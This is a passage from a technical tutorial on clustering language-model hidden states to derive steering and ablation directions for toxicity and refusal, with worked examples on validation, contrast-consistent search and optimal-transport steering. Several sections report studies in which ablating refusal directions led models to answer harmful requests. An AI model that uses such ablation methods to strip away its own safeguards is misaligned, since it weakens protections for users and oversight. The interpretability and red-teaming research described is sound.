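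A method that drops the assumption has to learn the shape of each cluster. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) does this for language models using a mixture of factor analysers. Each cluster is a Gaussian with its own centre and a few directions along which its points vary, and training fits the centres and directions together. The method compares points by how probable they are under each Gaussian, so a large distance from a cluster's centre counts for little along a direction in which that cluster is widely spread.

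Suppose a Gaussian fitted to one strip in the example has a variance of 12 along the strip and 0.25 across it. A point 5 away from the centre along the strip has a squared distance of 25/12 ≈ 2.1 after dividing by the variance. The point directly opposite the centre on the other strip is only 4 away, but its scaled squared distance is 16/0.25 = 64, so two such Gaussians separate the strips easily.

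The model has more values to estimate than k-means or a map. With ten directions per cluster in Gemma-2-2B, each cluster needs 23,040 numbers besides its centre, and small clusters may not contain enough separate texts to estimate them well. *From Directions to Regions* justifies the model by citing earlier findings that hidden states cluster by meaning and that the variation within a cluster is mostly limited to a few dimensions. If that is also true of toxic comments, the shape of a cluster, which neither k-means nor a map records, may be as informative as its centre.

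### Measuring the quality of a map

Researchers commonly use three measures to describe a trained map. The quantisation error is the average distance from a data point to its best matching unit. The topographic error is the share of points whose closest and second-closest units are not neighbours on the grid. The U-matrix, short for unified distance matrix, shows how far each unit's vector is from those of its grid neighbours, usually as a shaded grid. Large distances suggest a gap between groups.

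Suppose a row of four units has the one-dimensional vectors 0, 1, 5 and 6, and the data points are 0.2, 0.9, 5.1 and 6.3. Swapping the two middle units puts the same vectors on the grid in the order 0, 5, 1, 6.

| Order of the units on the grid | Quantisation error | Topographic error | Distances between grid neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 0.175 | 0% | 1, 4, 1 |
| 0, 5, 1, 6 | 0.175 | 100% | 5, 4, 5 |

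Both maps have the same quantisation error, because it depends only on the units' vectors. The single large distance in the ordered map shows the gap between two groups, but all the distances in the disordered map are large, so the gap can't be seen. A U-matrix is therefore hard to interpret without the topographic error.

The quantisation error depends on the scale of the hidden states, so it can only be interpreted by comparison. The average distance of the data from their overall mean can serve as an upper reference, and the error of k-means with the same number of centres, run from several starts, as a lower one. The upper reference is the error of a map with a single unit at the mean. If the map's error is much higher than that of k-means, the neighbourhood is probably still pulling units away from the points assigned to them. Adding units normally reduces the error even when the data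 contain no groups, so the error cannot determine the number of clusters.

The reference for the topographic error is a random arrangement of the vectors on the grid. A 4 by 4 hexagonal grid has 120 pairs of units, of which 33 are neighbours. If the vectors are placed at random, the closest and second-closest units will be neighbours 27.5% of the time, so the expected topographic error is 72.5%. A map trained at width 0.3 from random starting vectors could have an error close to this. A map that started from an ordered plane could have a low error, but much of its order would come from the starting arrangement.

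Plots are weaker evidence, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions and units that look orderly in a three-dimensional plot may be disordered in the other dimensions. Piras and colleagues plot their units and data on three principal components, with lines between grid neighbours. The units are well separated in the plot and cover the dense regions, but good k-means centres should do the same.

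On small grids, the U-matrix can make units at the edge look closer to their neighbours than they are. The copy of MiniSom in Cytoflow adds up a unit's distances to its neighbours by default. Edge units have fewer neighbours, so their totals tend to be smaller, and 12 of the 16 units on a 4 by 4 grid are at the edge. Using the mean distance instead avoids this problem.

The function has a second fault on hexagonal grids with an even number of rows, where its list of neighbours does not match the positions used in training. On a 4 by 4 grid, it leaves out some pairs of units at distance 1 and includes others at distance √3. This affects only the picture, because the training and the topographic error use the correct positions. For a map this small, the distances are easy to compute directly from the units' grid positions.

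### Neural gas

Neural gas, introduced by Thomas Martinetz and Klaus Schulten in 1991, keeps the idea of moving several units at once but has no grid. For each data point x, it ranks the units by how close their vectors are to x and moves them by the rule

w′ = w + a exp(−k/λ) (x − w)

Here k is 0 for the closest unit, 1 for the next closest and so on. The number λ sets how quickly the movement falls as k increases, and λ shrinks during training.

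In the earlier example with x = (1.2, 1), the middle unit is closest, the right unit is next and the left unit is last. With a = 0.5 and λ = 1, the middle unit moves 50% of the way to x, the right unit 18% and the left unit 7%. In the map with width 1, the left and right units both moved 30% of the way, because they were equally far from the winner on the grid. Neural gas moves the right unit by a larger fraction than the left because the right unit is closer to x.

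This makes neural gas less likely than k-means to get stuck with a poor set of centres, since units that start in the wrong place also move. It also doesn't force the data onto a two-dimensional grid. If the hidden states of toxic comments vary in five important ways, a flat grid has to fold to cover them, and some units that are close in the data will be far apart on the grid. Neural gas avoids this problem, but it doesn't directly provide a map of how the clusters are related. A researcher can recover some of that information by linking the two units closest to each data point, which produces a network whose shape follows the data.

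### When the grid is useful

The grid can help find good centres during training. A neighbourhood that starts wide and narrows later moves all the units into the data, so the result depends less on the starting vectors than it does in ordinary k-means. Running k-means from many starts, or using neural gas, serves the same purpose. If the final neighbourhood is narrow, all three methods search for much the same centres.

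A moderately wide neighbourhood can also help when data are scarce. Each unit's vector is also averaged over its neighbours' points, so it is less noisy than the mean of its own points alone. This averaging makes neighbouring units more alike, which works well if the behaviour changes gradually across the grid, but poorly if it consists of separate kinds, as the days of the week seem to.

Self-organising maps are most clearly useful for exploring a large dataset. MiniSom's documentation suggests about 5√N units for reducing N data points to two dimensions, or roughly 316 units for 4,000 prompts. On a map this size, a researcher can look for regions where the prompts share a topic or tone and use the U-matrix to find the boundaries between them. Larger maps take more computing. The open-source library torchsom (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2026) trains them on graphics processors and includes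 tools for clustering and plotting.

In the refusal study, the map has only 16 units, and the method doesn't use the grid after training. It subtracts the harmless mean from each unit and searches the resulting directions as an unordered pool. The same search could start from 16 k-means centres. Piras and colleagues compare their method with single directions and with attacks that alter the prompt, so their main comparisons can't separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of having several centres. One could separate the two by running k-means on the same hidden states from several starts, matching each centre to the closest map unit, and putting both sets through the same tests. A map with a wider neighbourhood would be a useful third comparison, because its grid would actually affect the directions.

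## Judging what the clusters mean

Clustering always returns clusters, even when the data contain no separate groups, so a researcher needs to know first whether such groups exist and then whether they are related to the behaviour.

### Clusters in data without groups

A standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, has one peak and no separate groups. K-means with k = 2 still splits it at zero and places the centres at the means of the two halves, ±√(2/π), or about ±0.80. These two centres account for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of two groups.

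| Data | Centres found with k = 2 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One normal population, variance 1 | ±0.80 | 64% |
| Two equal groups at ±1, each with standard deviation 1 | ±1.17 | 68% |
| Two equal groups at ±2, each with standard deviation 0.5 | ±2.00 | 94% |

The second row contains two real groups, but they overlap so much that the variance explained is barely higher than with no groups. The variance explained therefore means little until we compare it with the value for structureless data of the same overall shape.

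A suitable control is a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states. The covariance records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the n hidden states are x₁ to xₙ and their mean is m, each control point is

y = m + (g₁(x₁ − m) + … + gₙ(xₙ − m)) / √n

where g₁ to gₙ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, made afresh for every control point. This works even when there are fewer hidden states than dimensions. The researcher draws n control points, clusters them with the same settings as the real data, and repeats this perhaps 20 times. If the real clusters don't explain clearly more variance than the control clusters, there is no good evidence of groups.

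Beating the control shows only that the data are not one Gaussian cloud. Data with long tails can beat it without containing any groups. Hidden states recorded at every token can also beat it because of common words, since the thousands of occurrences of "the" tend to lie close together.

### Agreement across seeds and samples

Clusters should also stay much the same when the random seed or the sample changes. The Rand index measures how similar two clusterings of the same points are. It is the share of all pairs of points on which the clusterings agree, meaning that both put the two points in the same cluster or both put them in different clusters.

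When there are many clusters, two clusterings agree on a high share of pairs by chance. Two unrelated clusterings into 16 equal clusters agree on about 88% of pairs, which is (1/16)² + (15/16)². The adjusted Rand index rescales this share so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. With 16 equal clusters, agreement on 94% of pairs gives an adjusted index of only about 0.49.

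You can test the clusters across samples by splitting the texts into two halves and computing centres from each. You can then assign a third set of texts using each set of centres and compare the two assignments.

However, clusters can be stable across seeds even when the data has no separate groups. Suppose the data is a single Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along the other, which gives a total variance of 10. Splitting it across the long axis explains 5.7 of that variance, and splitting it across the short axis explains 0.6. Nearly every run of k-means with two clusters will make the first split, with centres about 2.4 either side of the middle. In a round cloud, all splits through the middle are equally good, so different seeds give different ones. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a reason to distrust the clusters, but agreement should be compared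 with the control, as the variance explained is.

### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how compact and well separated clusters are. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the other points in its own cluster. Compute its mean distance to the points of every other cluster too, and let b be the smallest of these means. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the clustering's score is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that points are typically closer to another cluster than to their own.

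The introduction to k-means used invented insults at (4, 0) and (4, 2) and threats at (−4, 0) and (−4, 2). If the clusters are insults and threats, every point has a = 2 and b ≈ 8.12, so the score is 0.75. If the clusters are the two lower points and the two upper points, a is 8 and b is about 5.12, so the score is −0.36. But if the model's later layers respond just to the second coordinate, only the lower-scoring grouping captures a difference that affects behaviour.

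Piras and colleagues used this score to compare a small map with human-made categories. Their harmful prompts came from SORRY-Bench, which sorts requests into four broad categories: hate speech, illegal harm, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice. A 2 by 2 map of the prompts' hidden states scored 0.408. Grouping the same hidden states by the four categories scored −0.168.

The map has an advantage in this comparison. Training moves its units close to the data, and each prompt joins the nearest unit, which produces compact clusters and so raises the silhouette score. The people who sorted the prompts went by meaning and never saw the hidden states. A method like this can score well even when the data has no separate groups. For example, splitting a standard normal distribution at zero gives an average silhouette of about 0.55. That figure is for two clusters in one dimension, and scores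 tend to fall as dimensions are added, so it isn't a direct benchmark for 0.408. Running the map on ungrouped data with the same covariance as the hidden states would provide one, but Piras and colleagues don't report such a control. They also don't specify whether they measured distances in all dimensions or only in the plotted ones.

The categories have a negative silhouette score, but they could still differ clearly in spread. Random labels would score close to zero, so the categories do worse than chance. This can happen if one category is spread widely around a more compact one. In a space of many dimensions, two points in random directions at distance R from a common centre are about 1.4R apart. If a compact category sits at that centre, the scattered points are closer to it than to each other, and they score about −0.29.

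Piras and colleagues wanted to know whether directions from a map are more effective than directions from the dataset's own categories. The silhouette can't show this. A direct test would compute a direction from each category's mean and measure its effect on refusal against that of the map's directions, but their comparison doesn't include this test.

### How many clusters

The error nearly always falls as k grows, so a better guide to choosing k is how much faster the error falls in the real data than in the control. The clusters should also agree across samples. Several values of k may meet both criteria. For example, SORRY-Bench divides its four broad categories into 45 narrow ones, and a model could represent both levels.

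Researchers who want directions often choose the number of clusters by its effect on the model instead. Piras and colleagues tried three sizes of map on Llama-2-7B. For each, they searched for the four directions whose removal made the model answer the largest share of harmful requests in a validation set. Removing the best four from a 3 by 3 map led the model to answer 35.1% of harmful requests, compared with 54.7% for a 4 by 4 map. A 5 by 5 map gave a similar result to the 4 by 4. Larger maps describe the data more finely, but they also give the search more combinations to choose from. There are 126 ways to pick four directions from nine and 1,820 ways to pick four from 16, so part of the improvement could come from having more options.

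Abdullaev and colleagues varied the number of clusters, k, from 1 to 15 for their method CHaRS, which shifts each hidden state by a weighted mixture of differences between cluster centres. They found no clear relation between k and the share of harmful requests that the steered models answered. For Qwen2.5-3B, k = 15 worked best when they added the directions and k = 11 when they ablated them. For Gemma-2-9B, 10 and 15 worked best with addition and 9 with ablation. If hidden states had a natural number of groups, we might expect the best k to be more consistent, at least within one model.

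Their main results for these two models use the best value of k, which favours clustering over the single direction. Suppose clustering makes no difference and the true success rate is 90% for every k. On 100 test prompts, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the best of 14 independent measurements would be about 5 points too high on average. Measurements on the same prompts are not independent, so the inflation is likely smaller. Measuring the final result on a separate set of prompts avoids the problem, as it does for the choice of layer.

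### Topic and behaviour

Even stable, well-separated clusters may group texts by topic. Abdullaev and colleagues sorted harmful instructions into ten clusters by their last-token hidden states in Gemma-2-9B. For each cluster, they made a word cloud of the most frequent words, listed example prompts and chose a name. The names include theft and fraud planning, malware, violence and terrorism, and deception and misinformation.

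The examples suggest that some clusters group prompts by the form of the request as much as by the type of harm. All four examples in the theft and fraud cluster ask the model to "outline" a plan or strategy. Prompts that encourage self-harm appear in three clusters, depending on whether they ask for instructions, song lyrics or a website. But topic sometimes outweighs form. A request to "outline" a guide to making a bomb is in the cluster on violence rather than the one on theft and fraud.

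Abdullaev and colleagues take the examples as evidence that k-means captures distinctions people can recognise. The examples probably do support this, but the researchers named the clusters after seeing them and chose which prompts to show, both of which can make clusters look more coherent than they are. A fairer test is to show readers four random texts from one cluster and one from another, and see whether they pick the odd one out more often than the one time in five expected from guessing.

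Clusters of prompts that a model refuses can only reflect how those prompts differ, such as by topic, wording or manner of refusal. They can't distinguish refusal from compliance, because the model refuses every prompt. A topic cluster can still produce a direction that affects refusal, because subtracting the mean of harmless prompts from the cluster's centre leaves what the harmful prompts have in common, along with the topic.

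To separate topic from behaviour, record both for every text and tabulate them against the clusters. In an invented example, 100 prompts about drugs and 100 about hacking fall into two clusters:

| Cluster | Drugs, refused | Drugs, answered | Hacking, refused | Hacking, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |

The clusters differ mostly in topic, but they may also reflect refusal. The model refuses 80% of the prompts in cluster A and 50% of those in cluster B. Among drug prompts, it refuses 80% of those in cluster A and 77 of 100 overall. Among hacking prompts, it refuses 80% of the few in cluster A and 50% of those in cluster B. The differences within each topic rest on only ten prompts per topic, so a researcher would need more texts from these small groups before concluding that the clusters reflect refusal as well as topic.

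### Why small differences disappear

K-means reduces the squared distances between points and their cluster centres, so with few clusters it separates the points along whatever varies most. Suppose topic divides the hidden states into two equal groups 10 apart, and the behaviour divides each of these into two equal groups 4 apart in a perpendicular direction. Topic then contributes 5² = 25 to the variance, and the behaviour contributes 2² = 4. With k = 2, k-means therefore separates the topics, and each cluster contains states both with and without the behaviour.

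With k = 4, the algorithm can find all four groups, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of differences grows. If five independent yes-or-no differences are larger than the behaviour, isolating every combination of those five and the behaviour takes 2⁶ = 64 clusters. With 4,000 prompts, each cluster would contain about 62.

Rare behaviours are at a further disadvantage. A group that contains 1% of the points and lies 10 units away from the rest adds about 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² ≈ 1 to the variance. Two groups of equal size only 2 units apart add the same amount.

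Piras and colleagues' figures for Llama-3-8B give a rough idea of the size of such effects. At the layer they chose for its effect on refusal, the means of harmful and harmless prompts were 2.07 apart. Harmful prompts were on average 1.14 from their own mean, and harmless prompts were 1.32 from theirs. In an equal mixture of the two, the difference between the means would therefore account for at most 41% of the variance in the space where they measured these distances. That difference includes any contrast in topic and style between the two datasets. They trained the map on the harmful prompts alone, where this difference is absent.

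### The criticism of contrast-consistent search

Researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to find out what a model knows without using labels. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search for this purpose. For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", and recorded a hidden state for each. They normalised the two sets separately to remove the effect of the ending itself. A probe then assigned probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two texts, and training reduced the quantity

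(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than knowledge to fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss under contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter q. The CCS loss is (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the question answered "yes" and "no". Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The proof shows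 that such a probe exists, but not that it can be linear or that training would find it.

Their experiments tested what training finds in practice, and included k-means with two clusters. On film reviews, using hidden states from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods separated positive from negative reviews well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. K-means now grouped the prompts by the added word, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The first principal component did the same, while contrast-consistent search found the added word with only some random seeds. A classifier trained with labels still worked well, so the hidden states still contained the information about the reviews.

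A more natural distraction had a similar effect. When each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the methods may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

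A prominent distraction doesn't always determine what a method finds. In another experiment, the examples showed Alice answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes then predicted her wrong answers for new texts about companies, but k-means and the principal component mostly still identified the correct topic.

Wording mattered even without a planted distraction. On questions about common misconceptions, an instruction to interpret each question literally raised accuracy with Chinchilla, especially for k-means and the principal component. Researchers who cluster prompts should therefore check whether the same groups appear across several templates.

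### Replies and later work

In 2024, Laurito and colleagues suggested removing the distraction by clustering the pairs of hidden states and normalising each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference between the two words and leaves the difference between good and bad reviews. But if the clusters correspond to the property of interest, normalising them removes that property instead.

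In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including prompting and probes trained on easier tasks. In one test, which used comments from news sites, the prompt specified one property, such as toxicity, but the comments also varied in another, such as sexual explicitness. Most methods found the more prominent property, whichever one the prompt specified. Combining several methods helped only partly, and no method was reliable across the tests.

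Toxicity was the more prominent property in the comments, so the methods did well when the prompt specified it. This is encouraging for work on toxic text, but only if the data include both toxic and harmless comments. Toxic comments alone differ much less in toxicity, so their clusters may follow the next most prominent property instead.

Unsupervised methods can work very well on a prominent concept. Canavan and colleagues describe earlier work that used internal coherence maximisation, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels, at least with small training sets. But *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also describes a task designed to make this method fail. The researchers labelled a poem as better if it contained the word "sun",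 but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing because the word, though easy to detect, has no special importance in the model's concept of a good poem.

### The theorem on disentanglement

The general problem predates the work on language models. A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each independent factor behind the data, such as the colour or size of an object in a picture. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that no method can find such a representation without assumptions about both the method and the data.

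The proof constructs a second set of factors that mixes the original ones but produces exactly the same data. For a simple case, let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables and define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then u and v are also independent standard normal variables. If z₁ is how hostile a comment is and z₂ is how formal it is, an account in terms of u and v fits the data just as well. More data wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because they predict the same data.

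*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem covers only independent factors, although the researchers expect a similar result for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that leads a method to the right solution in practice. Independent component analysis, for example, can recover factors up to their order and scale under assumptions of the kind the theorem requires: the factors are independent, they combine linearly, and at most one of them is Gaussian.

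The theorem is about coordinates, but clustering relies on an assumption too, that Euclidean distance reflects the differences of interest. Rescaling a coordinate can change which points are closest, as in the earlier example of two insults and a threat, even though no information has changed and a later layer could undo the rescaling. The hidden states alone don't determine which scale to use.

### Comparison with an untrained model

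Some clusters may come from the texts rather than from anything the model learned. One way to check is to run the same texts through a copy of the model with random weights and cluster its hidden states in the same way. Repeated words can form clusters even in this copy, because each occurrence of a token starts from the same embedding.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare trained and untrained versions of Pythia-70M. The autoencoders explained 80 to 90% of the variance in most parts of the trained model, and about the same share in the untrained one. Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute this similarity to regularities in the text. They conclude that training gave the hidden states a structure better suited to producing language, but did not make them more predictable.

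To show that the untrained hidden states are not just noise, they calculate that an autoencoder with 32 active latents could explain at most 6.35% of the variance of Gaussian noise in 512 dimensions. That limit is too low, because keeping the 32 largest of 512 independent normal coordinates explains about 32%. This is still far below 80%, so the correction doesn't change their conclusion.

In principle, the result also applies to clustering, because k-means resembles a sparse autoencoder that uses one latent of fixed size for each point. A high share of variance explained is therefore not evidence that the clusters reflect something the model learned. Comparing the trained and untrained models' clusters with the adjusted Rand index is more informative. A cluster that appears in both models may still matter. For example, swear words could form a cluster in an untrained model simply because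 they recur, and the trained model could use that cluster when it writes an insult.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that, within one trained model, autoencoders that explain a lot of variance don't always find latents that affect behaviour. Their autoencoders explained an exceptionally high share of the variance in the query and key vectors, which attention compares to determine which earlier tokens to draw on. They removed each of 1,024 latents in turn from a query vector that helps the model match a verb to a plural subject. About 11.0% of the latents weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half, compared with 11.6% of random vectors. In other parts of the model, the same approach found latents that did control the verb. Removing the ones for plural nouns made the model write "is" instead of "are".

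## Turning clusters into candidate directions

A cluster centre is a position in hidden-state space, but steering and ablation need a direction. The simplest way to get one is to subtract the reference mean, which is the mean m₀ of the contrast examples. If the contrast examples are harmless comments and cᵢ is the centre of toxic cluster i, the candidate direction is

rᵢ = cᵢ − m₀

With a single cluster, rᵢ is the difference of means. Steering along rᵢ with a strength of −1 moves the centre of cluster i onto the harmless mean.

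### Why subtract a reference mean

Hidden states have a nonzero mean. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) treat each hidden state as a sum of three parts: a multiple of the behaviour's vector, a background vector common to all the model's hidden states, and noise. Averaging hidden states over many texts cancels most of the noise but keeps the background vector. Subtracting the mean hidden state of other texts removes it.

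They tested this in GPT-2 XL with fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. For each genre, they computed the mean hidden state at layer 29 and listed the five words it most strongly predicted. Without the subtraction, all three genres gave the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After the subtraction, fantasy gave words such as "enchanted" and "magical", and sports gave "victorious" and "cheering". In GPT-J-6B, they steered with vectors for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. The subtraction raised accuracy at most but not all layers, including from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15.

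Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the mean of text resembling the model's training data instead of the mean of a contrast set. A direction for toxic comments computed this way would also include whatever distinguishes online comments from other text. Changing the subtracted mean adds the same vector to every rᵢ, so it can change all the cosines between directions without changing the clusters. The difference between two directions stays the same, because rᵢ − rⱼ = cᵢ − cⱼ.

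### The directions average to the difference of means

Suppose cluster i contains nᵢ of the n toxic points, so that its occupancy is pᵢ = nᵢ/n. If each centre is the mean of its cluster, then nᵢcᵢ is the sum of the points in cluster i. Every point belongs to exactly one cluster, so adding these sums gives the sum of all the points, n m₁. Dividing by n gives Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ = m₁. Since the occupancies add up to 1,

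Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ − m₀ = m₁ − m₀ = r

In an invented example with the harmless mean at (0, 0), each direction is the same as its centre:

| Occupancy | Direction | Cosine with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 0) | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | (1, 2) | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | (0, −1) | −0.29 |
| Weighted average | (1.3, 0.4) | 1 |

The difference of means represents the largest cluster well and the smallest one badly. Steering along it with a strength of −1 moves the smallest cluster's centre from (0, −1) to (−1.3, −1.4), so its distance from the harmless mean grows from 1 to 1.9. If that cluster is a real kind of toxicity, a separate direction for it could help. The identity limits how common such clusters can be, because the directions' components along r, weighted by occupancy, must average to the length of r and so can't all be negative.

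The identity is not evidence that the groups are real, because it holds even if we assign the points to clusters at random, provided that each centre is the mean of its points. K-means meets this condition almost exactly. The small error arises because k-means stops once its centres have nearly settled, and in Makarov's fits it was below 0.05% of the length of the difference of means.

The units of a self-organising map can deviate more, because training also pulls each one towards its neighbours' points. In the earlier example with groups at 0, 4 and 10 and a width of 1, the units average 4.62 and the data average 4.67. Replacing each unit with the mean of its own points after training restores the identity, but rescaling every direction to length 1 before averaging breaks it.

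The identity also limits what several directions can do together. Adding r₁ and then r₂ to every hidden state is the same as adding r₁ + r₂, so steering with any fixed mixture is steering with a single vector. If the mixture is weighted by the occupancies, that vector is the difference of means. Several directions can achieve something new only if the researcher picks the most effective direction or mixture, removes more than one dimension, or varies the direction between inputs.

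### Why the directions look alike

Each direction is the sum of the difference of means and the cluster's own deviation from the toxic mean:

rᵢ = (m₁ − m₀) + (cᵢ − m₁)

The first part is the same for every cluster. Suppose this shared offset has length 2, and each direction adds a deviation of length 1 at right angles to the offset and to the other deviations. The dot product of any two directions is then 2² = 4, and each direction has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. If the deviations had length 2, it would be 0.5.

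This example is slightly simplified, because deviations from the toxic mean average to zero when weighted by occupancy and so can't all be at right angles to each other. For 16 clusters of equal size whose deviations have length 1 and are spread out as evenly as possible, the cosine is 0.79.

Slices of one smooth cloud give the same cosine as well-separated groups if the lengths are the same, so a high cosine is no evidence that the clusters represent variants of one behaviour, and a lower one is no evidence of separate groups. For example, k-means split the earlier elongated cloud, which has no groups, into halves centred about 2.4 either side of the middle. If the harmless mean is 5 from the middle, at right angles to the long axis, the two directions are (5, 2.4) and (5, −2.4), and their cosine is 0.63. Measured cosines between refusal directions therefore need to be compared with cosines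 from ungrouped data.

Any two directions computed from the same reference point can look similar just because they share it. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) computes steering vectors between languages by subtracting the mean hidden states of their Wikipedia articles. The vectors from English to Chinese and from English to Greek both start at the English mean. If the three means were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two vectors would have a cosine of 0.5 even though no pair of languages was closer than any other. The study makes the vectors perpendicular before using them as the axes of a plot.

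A researcher can remove the component along r from every rᵢ to compare only what is specific to each cluster. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) applies the same operation to a direction for the difference between two instructions, removing the component along a direction that separates true from false answers. The paper cautions that other forms of information about the answer can remain.

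After this removal, the leftover parts of the cluster directions average to zero when weighted by occupancy, so with two clusters they point in exactly opposite directions, whatever the clusters contain. Negative cosines between the leftovers are expected and don't mean that two kinds of toxicity are opposites.

A centre may also give a broad direction. *From Directions to Regions* lists the words that cluster centres in Llama-3.1-8B promote, along with those promoted by directions of variation inside each cluster. In one example, the centre promotes words about superheroes in general, while separate directions within the cluster promote words about Superman and about Batman. Subtracting a reference mean from the centre would give a direction for the general theme but lose the finer distinctions.

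### Removing several directions

Ablating directions one after another doesn't always remove them all. Take two unit vectors at 60 degrees, u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and a hidden state x equal to u₁.

| Order of removal | After the first removal | After the second removal | Size of the component left along u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, then u₂ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| u₂, then u₁ | (0.75, −0.43) | (0, −0.43) | 0.375 |

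Removing u₂ first leaves a vector that still has a component along u₁. Removing that component brings back part of u₂, because the two directions overlap. Only perpendicular directions avoid this problem for every hidden state.

Repeating the two removals shrinks the remainder, but slowly if the directions are similar. Each further removal multiplies the remainder's length by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At 60 degrees, the length halves each time. With a cosine of 0.8, ten further removals reduce the length to 11% of what it was. A shared offset makes cluster directions similar, so successive ablation works poorly on them.

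The alternative is to remove the whole span, which is the set of all vectors that one can make by adding multiples of the directions. First replace the directions with perpendicular ones that have the same span. For two directions, keep q₁ = u₁, subtract from u₂ its component along u₁, and scale the result to length 1 to get q₂. Then compute

x′ = x − (x · q₁)q₁ − (x · q₂)q₂

The result has no component along u₁ or u₂, and the order makes no difference. In the example, q₂ is (0, 1) and x′ is (0, 0).

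Subtracting the original components in one step is not a substitute, because it removes the shared part twice. With x = u₁, the components have sizes 1 and 0.5, and subtracting both leaves (−0.25, −0.43), which points partly opposite to x.

Removing the span can also damage information unrelated to the behaviour. The span contains each direction rᵢ and every difference rᵢ − rⱼ, which is the difference between two cluster centres, so removing it makes all the toxic centres and the harmless mean coincide. Since k-means centres often differ mainly in topic or type of word, this may erase much of that information from harmless text too. Sixteen directions take up only 0.7% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, but they may contain a much larger share of the variance. Measuring that share on harmless text, before generating any output, would show how much the intervention removes.

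### Pairing clusters by optimal transport

Steering can also use a different direction for each token. CHaRS, introduced by Abdullaev and colleagues, clusters both toxic and harmless hidden states. It then chooses which harmless clusters each toxic cluster should move towards using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

Let the toxic clusters have centres cᵢ and occupancies pᵢ, and let the harmless clusters have centres gⱼ and occupancies qⱼ. The method has four steps:

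1. Run k-means separately on the toxic and the harmless hidden states.
2. Find a plan whose entries Pᵢⱼ give the share of all points that moves from toxic cluster i to harmless cluster j. Row i must add up to pᵢ and column j to qⱼ. The plan minimises the total squared distance, Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖cᵢ − gⱼ‖², plus a term that rewards spreading each cluster over several targets.
3. Give each toxic cluster a displacement dᵢ, from its centre to the average of its targets: dᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼgⱼ / pᵢ − cᵢ.
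4. For a token with hidden state x, add a Σᵢ wᵢ(x)dᵢ, where a is the steering strength and the weights wᵢ(x) favour the toxic clusters closest to x and add up to 1.

The displacements run from toxic to harmless, so a positive strength reduces toxicity here.

We can split the harmless points in the earlier example into two equal clusters, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), which keeps their mean at (0, 0). Without the spreading term, the optimal plan sends the toxic cluster at (1, 2) to (0, 1) and leaves the one at (0, −1) where it is, since a harmless cluster has the same centre. It sends two fifths of the cluster at (2, 0) to (0, 1) and the rest to (0, −1). The table compares this plan with one that spreads every toxic cluster over the harmless clusters in proportion to their occupancies.

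| Toxic centre | Occupancy | Displacement, cheapest plan | Displacement, fully spread plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | (−2, −0.2) | (−2, 0) |
| (1, 2) | 0.3 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −2) |
| (0, −1) | 0.2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Weighted average | | (−1.3, −0.4) | (−1.3, −0.4) |

The averages agree because the earlier identity extends to paired clusters. Makarov's proof first multiplies each displacement by its occupancy, which cancels the division by pᵢ:

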